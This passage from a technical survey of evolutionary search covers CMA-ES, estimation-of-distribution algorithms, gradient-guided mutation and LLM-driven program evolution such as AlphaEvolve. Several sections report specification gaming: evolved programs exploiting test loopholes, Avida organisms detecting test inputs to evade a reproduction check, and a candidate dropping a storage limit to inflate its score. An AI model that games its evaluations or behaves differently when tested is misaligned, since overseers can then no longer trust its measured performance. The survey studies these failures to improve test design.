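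Go-Explore, from Stanley, Lehman and colleagues at Uber, used a similar archive to play video games in which rewards are rare. It stored every new situation it reached, along with the shortest known sequence of actions that led there, then returned to a stored situation and explored from it at random. Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 that Go-Explore had beaten the human world record at Montezuma's Revenge, a game earlier methods had failed at.

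### When the score is not the goal

The main objection to targeting selection is that nobody has a fitness function for general intelligence. An experimenter has to use a stand-in, such as a set of tests, and selection will favour anything that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the tests.

The breeder's equation shows why a flaw in a test is worse than noise. Suppose a score is the sum of the wanted ability and the ability to exploit a loophole, both fully heritable, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. Keeping the best 10% of candidates raises the average score by 3.9 points, but only 0.8 points of that is the wanted ability. Repeating the test removes noise, but it doesn't help here because the loophole works every time. Stronger selection increases the ability to exploit the loophole faster, along with the wanted ability.

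Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms had surprised them. Three of them show how tests fail:

- GenProg, the program-repair system described earlier, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and the tests counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all the others perfect scores.
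- Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are safe to eat. They changed the safe objects at random in every generation, so that evolution couldn't build in the answer. But food and poison always appeared in alternation. The best networks ignored the objects and simply did the opposite of whatever had worked last.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms in Avida from evolving faster reproduction. His program tested each mutant separately and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs used in the test. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so that some passed the test by luck.

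The researchers eventually fixed all of these problems. Ellefsen and colleagues put the objects in random order, and Ofria began tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in its normal environment. Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to look for ways to exploit their own tests and to watch what the evolved candidates do. The stories come from volunteers, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen, though Lehman and colleagues think they are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

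Some suspicious results also turn out to be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem that seemed impossibly short. His team tested it on every possible input and found that it was correct. It worked by using the order in which the system applied its rules. A complete test like this shows whether a solution is correct, but it is possible only when the experimenter can list every case.

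General intelligence allows no such check, and the fixes above depended on someone noticing a problem. It would be much harder to notice that a candidate passes a broad test of reasoning through some regularity in the questions, as Ellefsen's networks did with the food, than to notice that a program has returned an empty list instead of a sorted one. New and varied questions in every generation would remove many of these regularities, but Ofria's experience suggests that this may not be enough, and that it helps to measure performance in normal use. For a machine with general intelligence, that would mean watching it do real work for a long time, which gives up much of the speed that made a direct test better than survival.

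Supporters of novelty search propose doing without a fitness function instead. Jeff Clune argued in 2019 that open-ended search, with environments that evolve alongside the agents, is probably the fastest path to general intelligence. But novelty search still needs a description of behaviour. For a maze robot, the final position is enough as long as the maze has outer walls. A mind can do far more things than a maze robot, most of them new and useless, and no one has found a description that would keep the search among the useful ones.

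## Variation guided by statistics and gradients

Selection can only choose among the candidates that variation supplies, and most random changes to a good candidate make it worse. Turing expected an experimenter to choose better mutations by tracing the cause of a weakness. A program can also choose better mutations without understanding the problem, by keeping statistics on which earlier changes helped. Where part of the problem has a gradient, the program can use that too.

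### Learning the shape of a valley

Plain ES adds noise of the same size in every direction. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns in which directions large changes are safe. Suppose a search has to minimise a loss that depends on two parameters, x and y:

loss = 100(x − y)² + (x + y)²

This loss forms a long, narrow valley along the line x = y, with its lowest point at (0, 0). At (10, 10) the loss is 400. Lowering both parameters by 1 brings it down to 324, but lowering only one of them raises it to 461. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes a loop with four steps:

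1. Sample candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around the current mean. A step size sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix sets its shape, by recording how much each parameter varies and how strongly each pair varies together. At first the shape is round.
2. Evaluate the candidates and rank them. Only the order counts.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best candidate.
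4. Blend the matrix with the shape of the selected steps, so that similar steps become more likely.

With two parameters, Hansen's default is six candidates, and the best three get weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. Here is one possible generation, starting at (10, 10) with a step size of 1:

| Step in x | Step in y | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.8 | 335 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 421 | 0.28 |
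| 0.7 | 1.1 | 491 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 525 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | 526 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 664 | 0 |

The mean moves to (9.5, 9.63), where the loss is 368. In all three selected steps, x and y changed in the same direction. If the new matrix takes 80% from the old one and 20% from these steps, the next cloud of candidates is about 14% longer along the valley than across it. The ideal cloud is ten times as long as it is wide, so the search needs many more generations to reach that shape.

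Two of the selected steps went uphill but still help find the valley's direction, because a step and its opposite stretch the cloud in the same way. CMA-ES also keeps a running sum of the mean's recent moves, which takes into account which way they went. Moves in the same direction add up and stretch the cloud faster in that direction, while opposite moves cancel. A similar sum controls the step size, which grows when successive moves agree and shrinks when they cancel.

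Once the cloud matches the valley, the search behaves as if the valley were a round bowl. Hansen writes that this can reduce the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on badly scaled problems. In 2003 Christian Igel used CMA-ES to solve the pole-balancing task in about 6,000 evaluations, compared with about 33,000 for NEAT. The comparison slightly favours CMA-ES, because Igel fixed the network's structure in advance while NEAT had to find one.

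The matrix for n parameters has about n²/2 separate entries, and the computation per candidate grows with n². In the table below, the time is Hansen's figure for a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 processor, and the matrix uses four bytes per entry. The last column uses Hansen's rule of thumb for how quickly the matrix can safely change, which implies that replacing most of its content takes about 4n² evaluations.

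| Parameters | Size of the matrix | Computation per candidate | Evaluations to learn the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 kilobytes | 0.3 milliseconds | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 megabytes | 0.03 seconds | 4 million |
| 100,000 | 20 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 40 billion |
| 1 million | 2 terabytes | 8 hours | 4 trillion |

Current processors are much faster, but the method is still practical only up to a few thousand parameters. If the valley is long in just one direction, the running sum reduces the number of evaluations to the order of n. Storing only one width per parameter would save memory but wouldn't help in the example, where the two widths are nearly equal and the valley runs diagonally. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) provides a framework for the variants that researchers continue to develop.

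### Which digits belong together

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms apply the same idea to strings of digits. They score a population, select the better candidates, fit a probability model to them and draw new candidates from the model (Hauschild and Pelikan, 2011, *A Survey of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*). The model replaces crossover and mutation. The simplest model records the share of 1s at each position and is enough to solve OneMax easily.

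The simple model fails when digits are useful only in combination. Hauschild and Pelikan use a string of 50 digits in ten groups of five. A group scores 5 points if all its digits are 1, and otherwise 4 minus the number of 1s. The best string is all 1s, which scores 50. But in a random string, a group scores 2 points on average if a given digit is 0 and 1.4 if it is 1, so selection favours 0s. In a run with 100 candidates, by generation 27 the simple model had converged on all 0s, which scores 40.

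Crossover has a related problem. Suppose one parent has 11111 in a group and the other has 00000. If the child takes each digit from a random parent, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five 1s, and most children score worse in that group than either parent. Cutting the string at a single point keeps neighbouring digits together, but this helps only if the designer knew which digits belong together. If a group's five digits were scattered at random over the 50 positions, a random cut would split them about 70% of the time. According to *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, genetic algorithms that don't identify and respect such groups almost always end up at the wrong answer on problems like this. Recombination worked so well in MacKay's model because each digit had an independent effect.

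Hauschild and Pelikan then used a model that treats each group of five as a single unit and stores a probability for each of its 32 combinations. The population converged on the best string in a little over 20 generations. This model already had the right groups, but other algorithms find them from the selected candidates. Suppose half of the selected candidates have 11 at two positions and the other half have 00. Each position then has a 1 in half of the candidates. If the two positions were independent, half of the candidates would have 01 or 10, but none do, so the algorithm can conclude that the two positions belong in the same group.

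The Bayesian optimization algorithm builds a network of such dependencies, adding links that improve the model's fit. Pelikan and Katzgraber (2009) found in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on the One-Dimensional Spin Glass with Power-Law Interactions* that a later version outperformed genetic algorithms with two kinds of crossover on a model of magnets whose interactions conflict.

Finding the groups requires a large population. Pelikan, Goldberg and Cantu-Paz (2000), in *Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, Population Sizing, and Time to Convergence*, estimate that the population has to grow at least in proportion to the number of groups, because when the algorithm tries to detect one group, the scores of all the others act as noise. The number of digits in each group matters even more. Among 100 random strings, about three have 11111 in any given group of five digits. For a group of 20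 digits, it takes about a million random strings to get one copy of the right combination, so a much smaller population is unlikely to contain a copy for the model to learn from.

### Mutations that a deep network can survive

Statistics based on scores alone cannot stop the search from slowing as the number of parameters, n, grows. Even after CMA-ES has turned a valley into a round bowl, Hansen's figures imply that the distance to the bottom shrinks by a factor of at most about 1.28 every n evaluations. Backpropagation can supply information that scores don't, even when the score has no gradient.

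Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, used gradients to limit the damage that mutations do. In a deep network, some weights affect the output far more than others, so adding noise of the same size to every weight often destroys what the network can do. Their program records a sample of the parent's inputs during its normal evaluation and uses them to compute, by backpropagation, how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight. It then divides the noise on each weight by that sensitivity.

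In the simplest example, one output is 100 times a weight and another is 0.1 times a different weight. Changing both weights by 0.1 changes the outputs by 10 and 0.01. Dividing each weight change by the output's sensitivity to that weight gives changes of 0.001 and 1, and both outputs then change by 0.1.

The method uses the gradient of the outputs, not of the error, so it shows how far each weight can safely move but leaves selection to find which direction is better. It therefore also works with novelty search, where there may be no score to improve.

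In one test, a recurrent network of about 1,300 weights had to classify short sequences of binary digits by whether they contained an odd number of 1s. Safe mutation succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 17 of 20 for ordinary mutation, and was significantly faster. On a maze task, it also evolved networks with up to 101 layers or about a million weights significantly more often than ordinary mutation did. This shows that large networks can evolve, although much smaller ones can solve the same maze.

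The best way to measure sensitivity depends on the problem. Adding up the gradients over many inputs saves computation, but it can make a weight look harmless when that weight raises the output on one input and lowers it on another. This shortcut was no better than ordinary mutation with a 16-layer network, but in the maze tests, with networks of 32 to 101 layers, it beat both ordinary mutation and a more elaborate measure. Lehman and colleagues could not say which properties of a problem determine the best choice.

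### Searching along an inexact gradient

Sometimes an engineer can compute a gradient that is only roughly right, called a surrogate gradient. One example is the smooth substitute for the firing rule that let backpropagation train a spiking network, and networks that round their internal values need a similar substitute. Following such a gradient can lead to the wrong place, while ignoring it wastes information. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, use it only to decide where to look:

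1. Keep the last few surrogate gradients, which span k directions among the n parameters.
2. Draw noise with half of its variance in those k directions and half spread over all n.
3. Evaluate the parameters with the noise added and with it subtracted, and move according to the difference between the scores.

Because real scores determine the update, the surrogate's errors only partly affect it. If the surrogate points the wrong way, the scores reverse its direction. To a good approximation, the average update always improves the score, however bad the surrogate is.

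Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated that searching along k surrogate directions in a space of n parameters helps when their correlation with the true gradient exceeds √(k/n). For three directions among a million parameters, the threshold is 0.0017. Three random directions would have about that correlation, so the surrogate directions only have to be better than random ones.

With a correlation of 0.1 and all the noise in the three surrogate directions, the paper's formulas imply that one pair of evaluations can capture about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length, roughly 2,000 times as much as plain ES. But a search confined to those directions can't find improvements outside them, so the method also spreads some noise over all parameters.

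In a test with a deliberately biased gradient, guided ES reduced the loss faster than plain ES and CMA-ES. It improved quickly while the surrogate gradient was useful, then slowed to the speed of ordinary random search. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) applies a similar method to networks with rounding, and describes it as orders of magnitude faster than a method that uses only random directions. Each step needs one backward pass for the surrogate gradient and only a few evaluations.

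Work in 2026 has focused on using the surrogate without distorting the search. Guided ES came with no proof that it converges, and according to *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), later proofs for similar methods covered only convex problems. That paper uses hints to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. *An Educated Guess* (2026) shapes the noise for neural networks and can correct the resulting bias afterwards. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) covers planning problems with whole-number decisions, where the loss is flat between sudden jumps and so has no useful gradient. It uses an approximate gradient only to choose where to sample.

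### Combining evolution with gradient training

Hybrid methods use evolution and gradient training on the same task. In *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a population of networks evolves, with each network scored on complete runs in an environment. A separate network learns by gradients from the experience the population collects. The program periodically copies this network into the population, where it competes with the others. This puts learned weights into the genotype, a form of Lamarckian inheritance that animals lack.

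Evolution can compare whole runs even when rewards are rare, and its varied population tries many kinds of behaviour. Gradient training makes small improvements to a behaviour that already works. Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, tested a hybrid of the two on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The hybrid learned to play better than either method alone, and needed less experience to do so.

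Another way to combine evolution with gradient-based learning is to give evolution a smaller problem. In *Evolutionary Action Selection for Gradient-based Policy Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) evolve the actions that a network chooses instead of its weights, then train the network on the improved actions. For a simulated robot with 20 motors and a network of 100,000 weights, the search would vary 20 numbers instead of 100,000. On difficult control tasks, their method outperformed the leading alternatives they tested.

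Gradients still mainly determine the weights in these hybrids, so their successes don't show that evolution can train large networks by itself. The hybrids are most useful when gradient training works but tends to settle on a poor behaviour too early. If the gradient is reliable and the first attempts are already good, the population adds little besides extra evaluations.

These methods all exploit regularities that carry over from one candidate to the next. CMA-ES needs a valley whose direction stays roughly constant for long enough to be learned, and its step-size control works poorly when scores are very noisy. In the parity problem with a hidden subset of digits, every wrong subset scores 50%, so the selected candidates are a random sample and a model of them gives no information about the hidden subset. Even plausible guidance may not help. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) tested whether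 language-model agents improve with fewer samples when the search distributes its noise according to credit for past failures, and found that they did not.

All of these methods are hard to apply to ordinary source code. It has no weights whose sensitivity backpropagation could measure, and the same position in two programs can hold unrelated instructions, so statistics about positions are little help in finding useful edits.

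## Variation proposed by language models

A programmer who can read source code can improve it without statistics about which positions matter, and a large language model (LLM) can do something similar. In the searches described here, the search software sends the LLM a parent program, often with its score and a few other good programs, and requests a changed version. The reply becomes the child, which usually runs, unlike a randomly edited program.

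Using a language model to propose variations resembles Turing's plan, in which an experimenter traces the cause of a weakness and thinks of a change that would cure it. How close the resemblance is depends on what information the model receives and whether it diagnoses the weakness correctly.

### Learning edits from programmers

Lehman, Jain and colleagues started this line of research with *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They used a 300-million-parameter model trained on edits that programmers had made on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model had learned to predict each edit from the old file and the programmer's short message about the edit's purpose. To mutate a program, they gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

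Lehman and colleagues first compared mutation by a language model with ordinary genetic programming on a standard test problem, in which a program has to add four binary digits and determine whether the sum is odd. They put up to five bugs into a correct version by misnaming the four variables and changing one number, then checked how often a single mutation repaired everything. With each added bug, random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed. It never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 tries, but the language model did fix all five.

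The reason is that the repairs have to happen together. If a random edit had a 1 in 50 chance of making each repair, it would have about a 1 in 300 million chance of making all five. The repairs are not independent for a model trained on a lot of code, because a programmer who notices one misnamed variable usually corrects the others too. The test covers only one mutation, so it doesn't show how many evaluations a whole search would save.

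The main experiment evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs. Each run started from one simple hand-written program, tested 1,024,000 candidates and kept the best one found for each cell of a MAP-Elites archive, whose 1,728 cells covered different heights, widths and weights. Most runs filled a large share of the cells. The model had not seen such robots in training, but it worked better when Lehman and colleagues made the programs look more like ordinary Python, so a good encoding for a language model to vary is one that resembles what people write.

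The model in this experiment received no scores. It made changes that a programmer might make, and only selection separated the helpful changes from the rest, so the model did not yet fill the role of Turing's experimenter.

Language models can also recombine programs. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes putting several parent programs into one prompt and treating the model's continuation as their child. On the same robot task, results generally improved with more parents in the prompt. A language model can combine the idea of one program with the structure of another, while ordinary crossover cuts programs at points that may not be meaningful.

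### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, used this kind of loop to find new mathematical objects, such as large sets of points with no three in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, is more general. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
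| Test of one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Programs the LLM writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better LLM | None | Better results |
| What the LLM receives | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, outputs and background material |

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats a cycle, which Novikov and colleagues illustrate with code that trains an image classifier:

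1. The system picks a parent from its database, along with other good programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt. In the example, this contains an older program that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the parent, which reached 86.2%, and a request for a new idea.
3. An LLM writes a short explanation and a list of edits, each giving a piece of old code and its replacement. In the example, it remarks that the network has only three blocks of layers, adds more blocks, and switches to a training method that penalises large weights.
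4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program, on easy tests first. Only programs that do well enough go on to the harder tests.
5. It stores the new program with its scores and output. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with several populations that evolve separately.

In the third step, the model makes a plausible guess that the network's weakness is having too few layers, and proposes a fix. This resembles the work of Turing's experimenter, but the model ran no experiment to find out whether this network was too small, and a textbook would recommend the same fix for almost any small network. The evaluator then tests whether the fix works.

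The prompt can also contain equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs. Turing wanted to teach machines through a similar channel, because rewards and punishments alone carry so little information. Prompting works for source code because people have written so much about code. No comparable literature explains what individual weights in a neural network do, so a language model has little information to guide its changes if the genotype is a list of weights.

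### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices the standard way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 and also works on larger matrices by treating them as grids of blocks. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer multiplications for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 48⁵ multiplications, or 255 million, with the new method and 49⁵, or 282 million, with Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes.

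Evolution worked on a program that used gradients to search for the multiplication method. The LLM rewrote this program, adding random noise and a penalty that pulls the numbers toward whole and half values, among other changes. It took 15 mutations to reach the final version (Google DeepMind, 2025). The score had two parts: the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and the share of random starts that reached it. Without the second part, most mutations would not have changed the score, so selection could rarely have favoured one program over another.

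Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that ask for an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing of shapes. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The candidates were again usually search programs, each given a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Programs selected early were good at making large improvements to a poor object, and those selected later were good at making fine adjustments to a good one. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), other researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems, including a version of the travelling-salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately.

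The other results come from Google's own computers. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers freed 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. Novikov and colleagues report a simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips that computes the same function, and faster kernels (low-level routines) for the matrix multiplications in AI training, which shortened the training of Gemini models by 1%. Another change made a routine that language models use constantly about 32% faster. Most of these percentages are small, but the programs run all the time on a great many machines.

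AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to a post by Google product manager Nawalgaria. Open-source versions include *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### New results in 2026

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, another open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to search for the largest number of cells that can be filled in a grid if no three rows and three columns may cross only in filled cells. For three grid sizes, the search matched upper limits that other mathematicians had already proved, which established the exact answer. With 11 rows and 21 columns, for example, the maximum is 116 cells. The paper also gave the first explicit lower bounds for 41 more sizes. Each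 size cost about $15 to $30.

Bhan and colleagues also ran the search on seven sizes with known answers, and it reached the best possible grid in four of them, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably below the true values. Of the seven programs that reached an optimal grid, two did little more than print a finished grid, so the language model had in effect written the answer into the code. Three others repeatedly removed some filled cells and put cells back in a fixed order.

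The design of the score also mattered, because it allowed a program with a promising but flawed idea to survive. Each program returned two grids. The first earned points for its filled cells but lost them all if it broke the rule. The second could break the rule and still earn partial credit if it had fewer violations than a random grid. Bhan and colleagues took this scheme from work at Google DeepMind that used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

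### Where the information comes from

AlphaEvolve evaluates thousands of programs where FunSearch evaluated millions, but it does not necessarily use less computation. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program. At that rate, 2,000 programs would take 200,000 compute-hours.

*GAE* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) reproduces results from ten runs per system on a physics task, in which a program has to find a formula for the motion of an oscillator. A leading method without an LLM had a typical error of about 1 part in 9,000. OpenEvolve, with 1,000 iterations, had an error about 28 times smaller, and the best LLM-based system had one about 140 times smaller. However, LLM-SR, an earlier LLM-based system, was barely better than the method without an LLM, so adding a language model doesn't guarantee a large gain.

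The bit count used earlier for hidden strings of digits also shows that selection can supply very little of an evolved program's content. Suppose a run tests 100 programs and records only whether each one beats the best so far. That gives at most 100 bits, enough to choose about 15 characters of code if each could be any of the 95 characters on a keyboard. The evolved programs are far longer. Exact scores and error messages in the prompt add some information, but nearly all the content must come from the starting program and from what the language model learned by gradient descent.

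### What the search contributes

This does not show how much the evolutionary loop adds to a good starting program and a capable model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The median path from the starting program to the best one was six edits long on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, so most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. In 118 of the 121 runs, this share grew as the run went on.

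The most common edit was changing a number, such as a step size. Larger changes to the program's structure were rarer but more useful, with about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether changing numbers requires a language model. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, froze their structure, and gave the adjustable numbers to Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past scores to choose the next settings to try. With only 24 evaluations, it improved 22 of the 36. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score that the full run eventually reached, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, the run ended at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

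A user could let the language model change the structure and leave the numbers to an ordinary optimizer. The matrix result and the search for oscillator formulas both worked this way. For the matrix result, gradients found the numbers.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases where a run had found a new best program and, for each, sent the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran and almost never matched the original, but typically reached 76% of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible. This is generous, because the 76% is a share of the total score, not of the improvement, so a program at that level may be worse than its own parent.

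A good starting program can account for most of a success. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a simple loop, with no population, for placing a given number of circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The language model Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, the scores and a list of ideas already tried, and wrote a complete replacement, which Sander's program kept only if it was better. The loop ran on a home computer for about eight hours, cost $27.72, and set new records for ten different numbers of circles, 2.4% to 5.4% above the old ones.

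But the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything, which suggests that the old records were weak. The next 14 iterations raised the total over all test cases by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that gain came from the first five, which cost $4.96.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, similarly evolved rules for deciding which intermediate results a language model should discard as it reads a long text. The model stores these results for every word, and the store can take up as much memory as the model itself. The final rule clearly beat existing ones when most of the store was discarded. With 88% discarded, it scored 84.6 on a test of finding information in long texts, compared with 69.2 for the best existing rule.

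The search had five stages, and people redesigned it between stages. The first three stages reached scores of 76.9, 83.0 and 83.6 while discarding only 12% of the store. The fourth reached 85.5, but its rule did very badly when it had to discard much more. Poudel and colleagues then chose new features based on the research literature and made the search discard 83%. The new starting program scored about 91.2, and evolution added about 0.2 by slightly changing two of its three weights. None of the five features from the first stage remained. Evolution mainly helped the researchers notice, when the search stopped improving, that they had given it the wrong features.

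Gideoni and colleagues found that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. Pelleriti and colleagues cite this result and add that evolutionary systems sometimes clearly beat independent sampling or refining a single program, but that the advantage is very sensitive to the task, the starting program, the scoring and the model. A user can test whether a population helps on a particular problem by spending the same budget on repeated prompts and comparing the results.

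### A pull toward familiar programs

The repeated lines suggest that language models return to the same few ideas. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this without selection. They asked a model to mutate a small program that steers a robot on a grid, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. They counted the different programs and the different skeletons, meaning the structure that remains when details such as "left" or "right" are blanked out. For comparison, they did the same with the classical operator of genetic programming, which replaces a random part of the program with a new random part.

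| Instruction to the model | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| (Random replacement, no language model) | 270 | 143 |

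The variety of programs depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, and it was hard to predict which wording would work. Most of the 50 instructions produced little variety. The median chain visited about ten skeletons, and many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini produced up to 301 when allowed to reason before answering.

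The count includes useless differences, so the random operator's high score doesn't make it better for search. The language for steering the robot was also tiny, and real systems, unlike this experiment, give the model scores and several parent programs. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how far selection would counteract the effect. Still, a population is meant to provide variety, and if an operator keeps returning to one skeleton, selection can only choose between details. An archive such as MAP-Elites can preserve different programs, but it can't make the model write them.

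Biological mutation is biased toward simple structures because of how genes build organisms. A language model's bias comes from what people have written, which helps when the solution resembles known code and hinders otherwise. Lehman and colleagues noted in 2022 that ordinary genetic programming can in principle search any space of programs, while a language model offers little help far from its training data.

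### Training the model during the search

The search can also change the language model by training it on the edits that worked, much as CMA-ES updates its sampling distribution after every generation. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues trained a model on the edits that had been accepted into the robot archive. The trained model wrote more programs that ran, filled more of the archive and found better robots. A second round of training brought smaller gains.

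Later systems train the model while the search runs. ThetaEvolve uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's edits on the problem at hand, and Chen and Cheng's GAE does the same with Qwen3.5. In each iteration, the model writes eight variants of one parent, and the GRPO method described earlier makes the better ones more probable. A second, smaller network learns which type of edit to suggest. Chen and Cheng compared GAE on the oscillator task with systems that leave the language model unchanged. The errors below are for a range of times that the search never used for scoring.

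| System | Language model | Runs | Programs written per run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unchanged | 1 | 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenEvolve | Qwen3.5, unchanged | 1 | 150 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PACEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unchanged | 1 | 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GAE | Qwen3.5, trained during the search | 3 | 1,200 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

GAE made about eight times as many attempts as PACEvolve, because it writes eight programs per iteration and PACEvolve writes one. Chen and Cheng describe the budgets as identical because every system ran for 150 iterations. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training the model from the effect of the extra network. In tests of 1,000 iterations, a version of PACEvolve did worse than GAE on average, but its best run had a tenth of the error of GAE's best run. Training the model during the search is a reasonable idea, and it could in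 principle reduce the bias toward familiar programs, but these results are too few and too uneven to show how much it helps.

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen the model's pull toward common edits. It makes successful edits more probable, so the model will write fewer unusual ones unless something else rewards them. GAE gives its smaller network a bonus for novelty but rewards the language model only for improving the score.

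### Problems with an automatic score

All of these systems need a program that can score any candidate. Novikov and colleagues name this as a limitation because it excludes tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, but candidates can then evolve to get high grades without having those qualities.

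Defining the score can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. One program in Poudel and colleagues' experiments dropped the instruction that limited how much it stored, so it stored everything and got an artificially high score. The researchers changed the evaluator to reject such programs. Less obvious forms of this problem are common. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems.

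Mathematics has a better way to check results, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can often verify it. Many new mathematical results that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 came mostly from single prompts, without evolutionary search.

With one prompt per problem, there is no population and no score to guide the next attempt. Any search happens in the model's own reasoning, where it can notice a mistake and change course without waiting for an evaluator. A strong enough model therefore doesn't need an outer evolutionary loop to find new mathematics. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from the much weaker Gemini 2.0 models, and newer models alone may now provide some of what its loop provided.

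The two methods also suit different problems. An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so selection can't separate nearly correct attempts from hopeless ones. A packing of circles or a chip routine has a precise score and can be improved in small steps, so a loop can run thousands of quick tests that reasoning can't replace. Measuring how much the loop still adds would require testing the same strong model on the same problems with the same computing budget, with and without the loop.

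## Systems that evolve their own search

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and made their training 1% faster, so it slightly sped up the production of one of its own parts. If a search could keep improving its mutations, its tests or its way of choosing parents, it might get faster over time. Researchers first tried this with the size of a mutation, which is much simpler.

### Mutation rates that evolve

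In evolution strategies (ES), the best amount of noise depends on the distance to the solution. Suppose the loss is a round bowl with 100 parameters, and the search makes one child at a time. Progress is fastest when the noise on each parameter is about 1.2% of the distance to the bottom, so at a distance of 100 the best noise is about 1.2. If the noise is still 1.2 when the distance has shrunk to 1, each child lands about 12 units from its parent, and almost no child is an improvement.

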